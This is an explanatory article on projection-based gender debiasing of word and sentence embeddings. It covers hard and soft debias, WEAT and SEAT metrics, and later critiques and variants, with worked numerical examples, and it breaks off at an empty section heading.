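# Projection-based gender debiasing of word and sentence representations in language models

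## What are embeddings, gender directions and projections?

Projection-based gender debiasing is a family of methods for reducing gender stereotypes in language models. A language model turns each word or sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and much of the difference between male and female terms lies along a few directions in the space of those vectors. The methods estimate such a direction from word pairs like "he" and "she", then subtract the part of other vectors that lies along it. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known version, hard debias, for single words. In 2020, Sent-Debias applied the subtraction to vectors for whole sentences. Researchers have since also tried the subtraction between the layers of a network, with less settled results.

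### Words as vectors

A static embedding gives each word one vector, regardless of context. Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly studied an embedding trained on Google News articles with word2vec, an algorithm that learns vectors from which words occur near each other in text. This embedding represents each of 3 million words and phrases as a vector of 300 numbers. Words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, and the differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". But the same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker".

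All uses of a spelling share one vector. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, encountered this with first names such as Will, which is also an ordinary English word.

The dot product u·v of two vectors u and v is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, so (1, 2, 0)·(3, 1, 5) = 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. The length of v is the square root of v·v, and a unit vector has length 1. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For unit vectors, the dot product and cosine similarity are equal, which is why authors often switch between them.

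### Finding a gender direction

The simplest gender direction is the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he", rescaled to length 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations along this direction and found "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at the "she" end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the "he" end.

A single word pair gives a noisy estimate of the gender direction. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and the difference vectors from different pairs are not parallel in practice. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, among them woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John, and combined them with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the unit vector along which a set of points has the greatest spread, or variance. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on.

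Their algorithm centres each pair by subtracting the pair's midpoint from both words, so that "she" and "he" become opposite points, each half the original difference away from zero. This removes whatever the two words share. Subtracting the average of all the differences instead would be a mistake, since that average is roughly the direction being sought. The algorithm uses the first principal component as the gender direction g. This component accounted for most of the variance, far more than the top component of ten random vectors does.

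If one direction is too few, a researcher can keep several components. These components span a subspace, which is the set of all vectors that can be built by scaling and adding them. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. A single direction dominated for ten English word pairs, but this is an empirical finding and may not hold for another model.

### The projection formula

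For any vector h and unit vector g, the number h·g measures how far h extends along g, and (h·g)g is the part of h that lies along g. Debiasing subtracts that part:

h' = h − (h·g)g

Suppose the gender direction is g = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let the embedding of "nurse" be h = (2, 1, 3). Then h·g = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part of h along g is 2g = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting it from h leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6, 3), which has no component along g because h'·g = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

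If "she" is at (0.6, 0.8, 1) and "he" is at (−0.6, −0.8, 1), the dot product of "nurse" with "she" is 5 before the subtraction, and with "he" it is 1. Afterwards both are 3. They are equal because "he" and "she" are mirror images of each other across g. Real pairs are only roughly symmetric, so hard debias has an extra step to force the symmetry. The subtraction doesn't change the third coordinate, which represents everything about nurses unrelated to g, or any gender information stored along other directions.

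For a subspace spanned by unit vectors b₁ to bₖ at right angles to each other, the formula subtracts the component along each vector: h' = h − (h·b₁)b₁ − … − (h·bₖ)bₖ. In mathematics, (h·g)g is the projection of h onto g, and h − (h·g)g is the projection of h onto the space of vectors at right angles to g. In debiasing, "projection" usually means subtracting (h·g)g from h.

### From fixed vectors to transformers

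A contextual embedding is a vector for a word that depends on the sentence around it, so "nurse" gets different vectors in "the nurse lost his keys" and "the nurse lost her keys". Most models that produce these vectors today are transformers, a network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Researchers first tried much of this debiasing work on BERT, a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google.

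BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a classification token (CLS) at the front. It first represents each token as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position and one for whether it belongs to the first or second of two input sentences. In the smaller standard version, each vector has 768 numbers.

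Twelve layers then update every token's vector. The vector a token has after a given layer is its hidden state, and each layer works by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + outputs of the attention heads + output of a small feed-forward network

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives the sum in this form for generative models, leaving out normalisation. BERT also rescales the vector after each addition. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because each layer adds to this total, if a debiasing method removes the component along g after layer 5, layer 6 can add some of it back.

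Attention heads move information between tokens, and BERT's smaller version has twelve of them in each layer. A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update the token "nurse", the head takes the dot product of the query for "nurse" with the key for every token in the sentence, then divides each result by 8, the square root of the number of entries in a key (64). The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, and a fourth matrix converts it back to 768 numbers, which are added to the hidden state for "nurse". If the query for "nurse" closely matches the key for "his", most of what the head adds to "nurse" comes from "his". A noun's hidden state can gain gender information this way even if its starting vector had none.

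The last layer outputs one vector per token, so a user who wants a single vector for the whole sentence has to choose how to get it. Devlin and colleagues used the final hidden state of the CLS token for classification. Many implementations pass this state through the pooler, a linear layer followed by the tanh function, which maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. *MABEL* (2022), a paper on reducing gender bias, uses the pooler's output as its sentence representation. Much of the literature on sentence-level bias measures the CLS vector, although Devlin and colleagues noted that it is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model is fine-tuned, that is, trained further on a task.

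Generative models, such as those in the GPT series, have nearly the same parts as BERT, but each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. They learn to predict the next token and write text by doing this repeatedly, whereas BERT learns to guess hidden words from the text on both sides. They have no CLS vector trained to summarise the input, so researchers often use the last token's hidden state to represent a sentence.

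### What researchers mean by gender bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues started from the intuition that a word is biased if it lies closer to "woman" than to "man", or the reverse, when its definition doesn't call for it. "Nurse", for example, lies closer to "woman" than to "man". Its closeness to "woman" alone would not be bias, since nurses and women are both people. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother", are exempt. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08, which is modest given that a random direction in 300 dimensions would give a little under 0.05. The striking cases are the occupations with cosines furthest from zero.

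These distances partly reflect facts about the world. Caliskan and colleagues found that how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in US labour statistics. Removing the association therefore also removes some accurate information, and whether that is a drawback depends on what the vectors are used for.

Bias of this sort is called intrinsic because researchers measure it on a model's own vectors or predictions, before anyone adapts the model to a task. Downstream bias appears in the decisions of a finished system. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the sentence "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming." A system that works out whom a pronoun refers to should pick the farmer. It is biased if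 it picks the farmer when the pronoun is "he" but the nurse when it is "she".

### WEAT and SEAT

The standard intrinsic measure for static embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), from Caliskan and colleagues, who modelled it on a psychological test of implicit associations in people. It needs two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In one of their tests X holds male names, Y female names, A career words and B family words. Each target word w gets a score:

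s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A d of zero means no measured difference. In the example, a positive d means male names lean towards career and female names towards family, and a negative d means the reverse, so a debiasing method should bring d closer to zero from either side. The value of d can range from −2 to 2, and reaches either end only if all the words in X share one score and all the words in Y share another. Caliskan and colleagues measured a d of 1.81 on this test for GloVe, a static embedding trained on web text. Psychologists often call an effect of 0.8 large, but that label fits poorly here because the "subjects" are words and not people.

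d measures separation relative to spread, so halving every score s(w) leaves d unchanged. A method could therefore shrink all the gendered differences in this way without lowering d. A large d can also arise by chance when the word list is short. A permutation test checks for this by reshuffling the target words between X and Y and counting how often the reshuffled lists give a bigger gap.

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to sentences as the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). The test puts each word into bland templates such as "This is…" or "…is here", takes the model's vector for each sentence, and computes the same d. On the career–family test with names, d was 1.74 for sentence vectors made by averaging GloVe vectors and 0.08 for BERT's CLS vector.

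May and colleagues warn that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence, so this result does not mean that BERT is almost free of the stereotype. BERT's results were also inconsistent. A test linking gender to maths versus arts was highly significant (p = 0.00001), but a nearly identical test using science versus arts was not (p = 0.14). May and colleagues suspected that the templates are less neutral than they look, or that cosine is a poor measure of similarity for such models. A lower SEAT score therefore does not necessarily mean that a debiasing method has reduced bias.

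### Do intrinsic scores predict decisions?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether WEAT scores for static embeddings in English and Spanish rise and fall with the errors of systems trained on those embeddings. They increased and decreased the bias in the embeddings, then used them to train systems for pronoun resolution or hate-speech detection. Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT scores and errors were positively correlated in a few conditions, but most conditions showed no correlation or a negative one.

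Part of the mismatch may come from the word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT words drawn from the downstream test data, and found moderate to high correlations for pronoun resolution but little or none for hate speech. Even when the WEAT score was zero, F1 (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) still differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. WEAT is therefore not much use as a general test for harm, because it predicts harm only when its word lists have been fitted to the task in advance.

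Evidence from current generative models supports the same conclusion, though it concerns class rather than gender. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured how strongly eight models associated elite Chilean surnames with high status, then had them score otherwise identical applications. Gemini 3.6 Flash had one of the strongest associations, but the surnames had practically no effect on its decisions. Across the models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although eight models are too few to estimate it precisely.

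### Two sexes, one language

Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 304 papers and found that most treat gender as binary and study only English or another language with plentiful data. A gender direction estimated from he–she pairs also treats gender as binary, because it can only place a word for a non-binary person somewhere along a single male–female axis.

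Fixing the second is harder than translating the word lists. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that in an existing Spanish version of WEAT, nearly all the nouns for science ("ciencia", "geometría") and for art ("escultura", "novela") were grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender sit closer together in such embeddings, so the cosines reflect both grammar and stereotype, and the researchers had to rewrite much of the test.

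## How does hard debias remove a gender direction from word embeddings?

Given a gender direction g, hard debias changes the word vectors in two steps. Neutralising subtracts the component along g from the vectors of words whose definitions don't specify a gender, such as "nurse". Equalising repositions the vectors of pairs such as "man" and "woman" so that every neutralised word is equally similar to both words in a pair.

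### A forerunner

Subtracting a gender direction from word embeddings slightly predates hard debias. Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers. Schmidt then subtracted from every word its component along "he" minus "she", and after that its component along "man" minus "woman". Before the subtraction, the nearest neighbours of "she" included "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards, "he" was the nearest other word, and "guy" had risen from 1,826th place to about sixth. Schmidt wanted to study how students write about men and women, not to repair the embedding. Some words that became near neighbours after the subtraction show how students describe men and women differently, such as "genius" for men and "goddess" for women.

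Schmidt's two directions are not at right angles, so the second subtraction puts back a little of what the first removed. PCA avoids this because its components are always at right angles. The larger difference is that Schmidt removed gender from every word, including "he" and "she", whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted "queen" to stay female and "receptionist" to lose its gender association. They therefore needed a list of words to exempt.

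### Which words keep their gender

Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled every vector to length 1 and worked mainly with 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases. They listed the gender-specific words rather than the neutral ones because there are far fewer gender-specific words. They searched for dictionary definitions containing words such as "female", "brother" and "wife", then went through the results by hand and kept 218 words. They treated doubtful cases as neutral, including "vest", whose definition mentions men.

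The list includes "he", "mother" and "king", but also "housewife", "ballerina", "diva" and "feminism". Neutralising skips these words, so they keep their whole gender component, whether it comes from their definitions or from a stereotype.

To cover all 3 million entries in the Google News embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of vectors with a flat boundary. It labeled 6,449 words as gender-specific and the remaining 99.8% of the vocabulary as neutral. In cross-validation, its accuracy was 95% when both classes had equal weight, but its F-score was only 0.63, because gender-specific words are so rare that even a low error rate on neutral words produces many false positives. The extended list is therefore rough. They also say that the choice of words is subjective and should ideally suit the application.

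### Why each pair is centred on its own mean

The paper describes the PCA step in two incompatible ways. According to one passage, the researchers ran PCA on the ten difference vectors, but the formal algorithm subtracts each pair's mean from both of its words. A comment in the code of Responsibly, an open-source reimplementation, calls the first description a mistake and points to the original code, which centres each pair. Running standard PCA software on the difference vectors can lose the gender direction entirely.

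Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two words of pair i, with difference dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ and mean μᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2. Then:

aᵢ − μᵢ = dᵢ/2 and bᵢ − μᵢ = −dᵢ/2

PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean of all the data points, but these centred vectors already sum to zero, so there is nothing to subtract. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, prove formally that hard debias is PCA on these centred vectors. The matrix whose top eigenvector becomes g is:

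C = Σ ½[(dᵢ/2)(dᵢ/2)ᵀ + (−dᵢ/2)(−dᵢ/2)ᵀ] = ¼ Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ

PCA therefore picks the unit vector g that maximizes Σ(g·dᵢ)². If the pairs share a difference, every dᵢ has a large component along it and adds to the sum, so PCA retains the average gender difference.

Standard PCA on the differences would first subtract their average d̄, then maximise Σ(g·(dᵢ − d̄))². This removes what the pairs have in common and keeps only how they differ. If all ten differences were identical, every dᵢ − d̄ would be zero.

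Four made-up unit vectors show how badly this can go:

- she = (0.48, 0.60, 0.64), he = (−0.60, 0.48, 0.64)
- woman = (0.60, 0.48, 0.64), man = (−0.48, 0.60, 0.64)

The differences within the two pairs are (1.08, 0.12, 0) and (1.08, −0.12, 0). Centring each pair on its own mean gives ±(0.54, 0.06, 0) and ±(0.54, −0.06, 0). These points vary mostly along the first coordinate, so PCA gives the gender direction g = (1, 0, 0), which accounts for 99% of the variance. If we instead centre the differences by subtracting their average, (1.08, 0, 0), we get (0, 0.12, 0) and (0, −0.12, 0). PCA then returns (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to g.

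Using the raw differences without subtracting their average is harmless. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (Dev and Phillips, 2019) stacks the differences into a matrix and takes its top singular vector, which is the same g. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) states the assumption that the differences average to zero. Taken literally, this would mean the pairs have no consistent gender difference, but the paper's formula doesn't subtract the average, so it still gives the right direction.

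### Is one direction enough?

Bolukbasi and colleagues used only the first component as the gender direction. Kresin and colleagues examined that choice on GloVe, word2vec and FastText, another static embedding. The first component explained about 48% of the variance in the pair differences, and the first five explained nearly 80%. Removing the first component reduced "direct bias", the average absolute projection of neutral words onto the gender direction, to nearly zero in all three embeddings. Removing more components barely changed that score, but moved the vectors further and changed more of each word's nearest neighbours.

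The fall in direct bias is weak evidence, because a method that subtracts the component along g must bring a score measured along g to zero. In an example in Responsibly's documentation, hard debias lowers the score from 0.073 to about 0.000000002, which confirms only that the code works. In the study by Kresin and colleagues, WEAT scores, which don't depend on g in this way, fell less and changed unevenly as more components were removed.

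The method also assumes that gender lies along straight lines in the embedding space. Vargas and Cotterell tested this by building curved versions of hard debias with kernels, functions that let PCA find non-linear structure. The curved versions, which used five kernels and mixtures of them, did about as well as the original on WEAT, tests of professions and a word-similarity benchmark. They concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the bias. The versions could also have scored similarly because they miss the same bias.

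### Neutralise and equalise

Write w_B for the part of a word vector w that lies in the gender subspace B. With a single direction, w_B = (w·g)g. Neutralising subtracts this part and rescales the result to length 1:

w' = (w − w_B) / |w − w_B|

Suppose "nurse" is (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) in the example above. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), which has length 0.8, and dividing by that length gives the neutralised vector (0, 0.8, 0.6). The similarity of "nurse" to "woman" falls from 0.97 to 0.77, while its similarity to "man" rises from 0.40 to 0.86, so "nurse" is now slightly closer to "man". This happens because "man" and "woman" also differ in the second coordinate, which neutralising does not remove. In a real embedding, such a difference could come from the other uses of "man".

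Equalising removes this leftover difference. It takes an equality set E, usually a pair, whose words should differ only in gender. Let μ be the mean of the words in E, and let ν = μ − μ_B be the mean without its gender component. Each word w in E becomes:

w' = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) · (w_B − μ_B) / |w_B − μ_B|

The first term gives all the words in the set the same non-gender part. The second gives each word a gender component just large enough to bring its length to 1. For a pair of words and a single gender direction g, the two words become ν + yg and ν − yg, with y = √(1 − |ν|²), as Sugino and Itoh (2025) write it in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*.

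For "man" and "woman", μ = (0.06, 0.54, 0.64), so ν = (0, 0.54, 0.64) and y = √0.2988 ≈ 0.55. The new vectors are (0.55, 0.54, 0.64) for "woman" and (−0.55, 0.54, 0.64) for "man".

| Similarity | Original | After neutralising "nurse" | After also equalising the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse–woman | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| nurse–man | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| woman–man | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Every neutralised word is exactly as similar to one word in an equalised pair as to the other. The two equalised words differ only within the gender subspace B, and a neutralised word has no component in B, so its dot product with their difference is zero. Hard debias leaves "man" and "woman" about as far apart as before.

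Equalising centres the gender components before scaling them because both words in a pair can lie on the same side of zero. In the Google News embedding, "male" and "female" both lie on the female side, with "female" further out. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "male nurse" may be the cause. Scaling without centring would give both words the same vector.

Equalising removes both unwanted and useful differences between paired words. One unwanted difference was that "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", even allowing for the usual gap between female and male words. But equalising also removes a useful difference in meaning, since "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation.

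### The soft variant

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed soft debiasing for users who want to change the embedding less. It looks for one matrix T to apply to the whole vocabulary, and chooses the T that minimises:

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W holds all the word vectors as columns, N holds the neutral ones, and B holds the gender direction. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures how much the dot products between words change, and the second measures how much the neutral words still overlap with the gender direction. λ sets the balance between the two terms. When λ is very large, the neutral words lose their whole gender component, as in neutralising. Bolukbasi and colleagues used λ = 0.2.

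For 400,000 words, the first term involves a matrix with 400,000 rows and columns. Factorising W reduces the calculation to a 300 by 300 matrix, which a computer can handle easily. In the paper's tests, soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes than hard debias.

Sugino and Itoh use a simpler method to remove only part of the gender component. They subtract θ(w·g)g from the word vector w, where θ ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (full neutralising), and the user sets θ separately for each category of words. They developed the method for Japanese embeddings, where the effect of debiasing on word meaning differed greatly between categories.

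### What the original evaluation found

Bolukbasi and colleagues evaluated hard debias mainly with analogies. They searched the embedding for word pairs whose difference was nearly parallel to "she" minus "he". The two words also had to lie within distance 1 of each other, so that they were related in meaning. Ten US crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. In the original embedding, a majority called 29 pairs (19%) stereotyped, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. After hard debias, this fell to 9 pairs (6%), while the number of appropriate analogies, such as queen–king, stayed about the same.

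The geometry nearly guarantees this result, which makes it less impressive. Two neutralised words differ by a vector with no component along g. Once "she" minus "he" lies exactly along g, a pair of neutralised words scores zero and cannot reach the top 150, however stereotyped it is by other measures. The nine remaining stereotyped pairs, which include hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer and maid–housekeeper, each contain a word from the list of 218 that neutralising skips. The crowd workers' ratings therefore mostly test the choice of words on that list.

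Analogies have another weakness as a test of bias. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out that standard solvers never return a word from the question, so they cannot complete "man is to doctor as woman is to…" with "doctor", arguably the unbiased answer. When the researchers removed this restriction, the usual solver answered "doctor", and it completed the analogy in the hard-debias paper's title with "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker". But an unrestricted solver often just repeats an input word. It also completes "man is to king as woman is to…" with "king", and its accuracy on ordinary analogies fell from 0.74 to 0.21. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings are biased but doubt that analogies are a good way to show it.

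The evidence that hard debias does little damage is stronger. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran two benchmarks that compare the embedding's similarities with human judgements (RG and WS), and one that tests analogies. The scores on the full embedding were:

| Embedding | RG | WS | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Hard debias | 76.5 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Soft debias | 76.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |

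These changes are small because an occupation word whose vector has the average cosine of 0.08 to the gender direction loses 0.08², or 0.6%, of its squared length.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked at indirect bias, meaning similarity between two neutral words that comes from gender. They measured it by how much of the similarity disappears once g is gone:

β(w, v) = (w·v − cos(w − w_B, v − v_B)) / (w·v)

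Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" (β = 67%). Before debiasing, "receptionist" was among the five occupations furthest towards "softball" on a line from "football" to "softball". After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" entered the top five and "receptionist" dropped out, but "bookkeeper" stayed in the top five, in fourth place. The researchers considered this encouraging but not proof, since nobody knows how much of such a similarity ought to remain. Later work found that gender can still be recovered from neutralised words in other ways.

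### Projecting every word

Dev and Phillips asked whether the word lists and the equalising step are needed. Their alternative subtracts the component along g from every word vector, including those for "he" and "she", with no further steps. The vectors then span 299 dimensions instead of 300. Dev and Phillips compared this method with hard debias on a GloVe embedding of 100,000 words trained on Wikipedia.

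They devised two tests. The coherence test ranks professions by similarity to the average male word, ranks them again by similarity to the average female word, and correlates the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical. The quality test counts how often an analogy such as "man is to woman as doctor is to…" returns a synonym or plural of the same profession.

| Test | Original | Hard debias | Projection of all words |
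|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (higher is better) | 0.798 | 0.917 | 0.996 |
| Quality (higher is better) | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.283 |
| WEAT (closer to 0 is better) | 1.623 | 1.221 | 1.233 |
| WordSim similarity (higher is better) | 0.637 | 0.537 | 0.627 |
| Google analogies (higher is better) | 0.623 | 0.561 | 0.565 |

Dev and Phillips conclude that plain projection debiases better than hard debias, but their hard-debias scores are suspiciously poor. If hard debias equalises the test's gendered pairs and neutralises the professions, the test's two rankings must be identical, and the coherence score should be 1. The WordSim score also fell by 0.1, although Bolukbasi and colleagues saw almost no change on the same benchmark with a different embedding. Dev and Phillips's printed equalise formula also differs from the original. It replaces ν, the pair's mean without its gender component, with the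 gap between the pair's mean and the average of all the pairs' means. If their code follows that formula, they compared projection with an algorithm other than hard debias.

The WEAT result is more informative. Projection scored about the same as hard debias without a list of exempt words, so the extra steps in hard debias seem to add little on that measure. However, projection also gives "he" and "she" almost the same vector, which is unacceptable if an application relies on the embeddings to encode that a father is male.

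Dev and Phillips also found a gender direction without matched pairs, by subtracting the average vector of ten common male names from that of ten common female names. Its cosine similarity with the direction from word pairs was 0.81. Because it needs only names, this method can be used for groups that have typical names but no equivalent of "he" and "she". Projecting out a direction between European American and African American names lowered a WEAT score for positive and negative associations from 1.80 to 0.43. The test used different names from those that defined the direction.

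### More than two groups

A direction between two sets of names still handles only two groups at a time. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended hard debias to several groups by giving each defining set one word per group. They subtract the set's mean from each of its words, pool the results from all the sets, and run PCA as before. With three groups, the centred vectors in a set sum to zero and so lie in a plane, rather than on a single line as with two groups. Separating all three groups therefore generally takes more than one component. Neutralising and equalising work unchanged because their formulas already allow larger sets and subspaces.

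Manzini and colleagues tested this on word2vec embeddings trained on about 56 million Reddit sentences written by US users. They measured the average cosine distance between group words, such as "church" and "mosque", and words that should not be associated with them, such as "violent". A distance of 1 means the vectors are at right angles on average.

| Category | Original | Hard debias | Soft debias |
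|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All the distances moved towards 1, and the changes were statistically significant. But the measure averages over the groups instead of comparing them. Moving every religion away from "violent" by the same amount would improve the score, even if one religion stayed much closer to it than the others. The table therefore cannot show that the method treats groups more evenly.

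Hard debiasing had small side effects on language tasks. It lowered F1 for part-of-speech tagging by about 0.01 when applied to gender or race and 0.03 when applied to religion, while scores for named entity recognition rose slightly. Many of these changes may be noise.

The analogies in the paper are less reliable, but the debiasing formulas don't depend on them. Nissim and colleagues found that the paper's first version accidentally ran its queries backwards, so the analogy in the title was the reverse of what the embedding produced. In a later version, the reported answer "warzone" for "Muslim" ranked about 7,000th on average among the candidates.

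Treating race and gender separately can also miss stereotypes specific to African American women, for example. In *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022) look for the single direction closest to the gender, race and religion subspaces at once, then neutralise and equalise along it with the original formulas.

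## Is the gender information gone once the direction is removed?

After hard debias, a neutralised word such as "nurse" has no component along the gender direction g, but the rest of its vector still shows that it used to lean female. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed this with a few simple tests in *Lipstick on a Pig*. Later researchers responded by removing better-chosen directions, then more directions, and finally patterns that no single direction captures.

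### Recovering gender from neutralised words

Gonen and Goldberg tested the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe, a variant of GloVe whose training pushes gender information into the last coordinate of each vector. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and labelled every other word male or female according to whether it leaned toward "he" or "she" before debiasing. Then they tried to recover those labels from each embedding's debiased vectors.

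The first test used the 500 words that leaned furthest male before debiasing and the 500 that leaned furthest female. K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors without using labels, split these words into two clusters. In the hard-debiased embedding, the clusters matched the original male or female leaning of 92.5% of the words, where a random split would match about half.

The second test correlates each word's original lean with the share of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male. The third test uses a support vector machine with a curved boundary, trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most strongly leaning words, to label the other 4,000.

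| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard debias | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering: words matching their label | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbours: correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours: correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier: accuracy on unseen words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

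They also ran three WEAT tests on the hard-debiased embedding, using first names to stand for men and women. Male names were still more strongly associated with career words and female names with family words, with a p-value that rounded to zero. The tests of maths versus arts (p = 0.00016) and science versus arts (p = 0.047) were significant too.

The clustering result probably overstates how much stereotype survives. The most female-leaning words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning include "training_camp", "teammates" and "knee_surgery". An algorithm that only separated sports news from articles about family and fashion would score well, and nobody would want a debiasing method to make "breastfeeding" and "training_camp" neighbours. The test on professions is less open to this objection. Its correlation fell further than the others but was still strong at 0.606.

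### Why similarly stereotyped words stay together

The dot product of two word vectors is the product of their components along g plus the contribution of the remaining dimensions. Neutralising removes only the first term. For two occupations with the average component of 0.08, that term is about 0.006, far too small for its removal to separate "nurse" from "receptionist". Gonen and Goldberg point out that most word pairs across the whole vocabulary keep nearly the same similarity. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

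In the following made-up example, the first coordinate is the gender direction. The second could be any feature that correlates with gender in text, such as whether a word appears more in articles about care or about sport.

| Word | Original | Gender direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) | (0, 0.6, 0.3) |
| receptionist | (0.3, 0.5, −0.3) | (0, 0.5, −0.3) |
| captain | (−0.4, −0.5, 0.1) | (0, −0.5, 0.1) |
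| rookie | (−0.3, −0.6, −0.1) | (0, −0.6, −0.1) |

All four words now score zero on the gender direction, but the sign of the second coordinate still sorts them perfectly. The cosines change only slightly, falling from 0.64 to 0.54 between "nurse" and "receptionist" and rising from −0.85 to −0.79 between "nurse" and "captain".

Gonen and Goldberg argue that these leftover links matter more in practice than analogies do. Suppose a system is trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men. Even without seeing "he" or "she", it can learn to score some words that men tend to use in their CVs higher, and then do the same for words near them in the embedding space. They think the gender direction is a good way to measure a word's association with gender, but that it holds only part of that association.

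### Removing a frequency component first

In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspected that hard debias fails partly because it estimates the gender direction, g, badly. Common and rare words occupy different regions of an embedding regardless of meaning, so the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" may partly reflect how often each word occurs. To check, they trained GloVe twice, the second time with extra copies of sentences containing "boy". The length of the boy–girl difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman, and its angle to the other pairs' differences also changed.

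Their method removes one extra component before applying hard debias. To choose it, the method tries removing the embedding's principal components one at a time, each time applying hard debias and running the k-means test on the 1,000 most strongly leaning words. It selects the component whose removal makes the clusters match gender least well. This was the second component for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

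| Clustering accuracy, 500 male and 500 female words | Original | Hard debias | Double-Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| word2vec | 99.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |

These scores are weak evidence because the method chooses its component using the same test later used to evaluate the result. The procedure also doesn't check that the chosen component is related to frequency. The test seems sensitive to setup details too, since Gonen and Goldberg got 92.5% for hard-debiased word2vec, while Wang and colleagues got 74.3%.

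Results are mixed on tests that were not used to make the choice. The WEAT score for careers and family in GloVe was 1.81 originally, 1.55 after hard debias and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias, so the extra frequency step barely changed it. The step helped more in pronoun resolution. On one type of sentence, the original embedding gave an F1 score 29.0 points higher when the answer fitted the stereotype than when it didn't. Hard debias cut this gap to 19.7 points and Double-Hard Debias cut it to 7.7. However, hard debias without any exempt words cut it to 10.4 points, so the frequency step may account for only a small part of the improvement.

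### Repeating the projection

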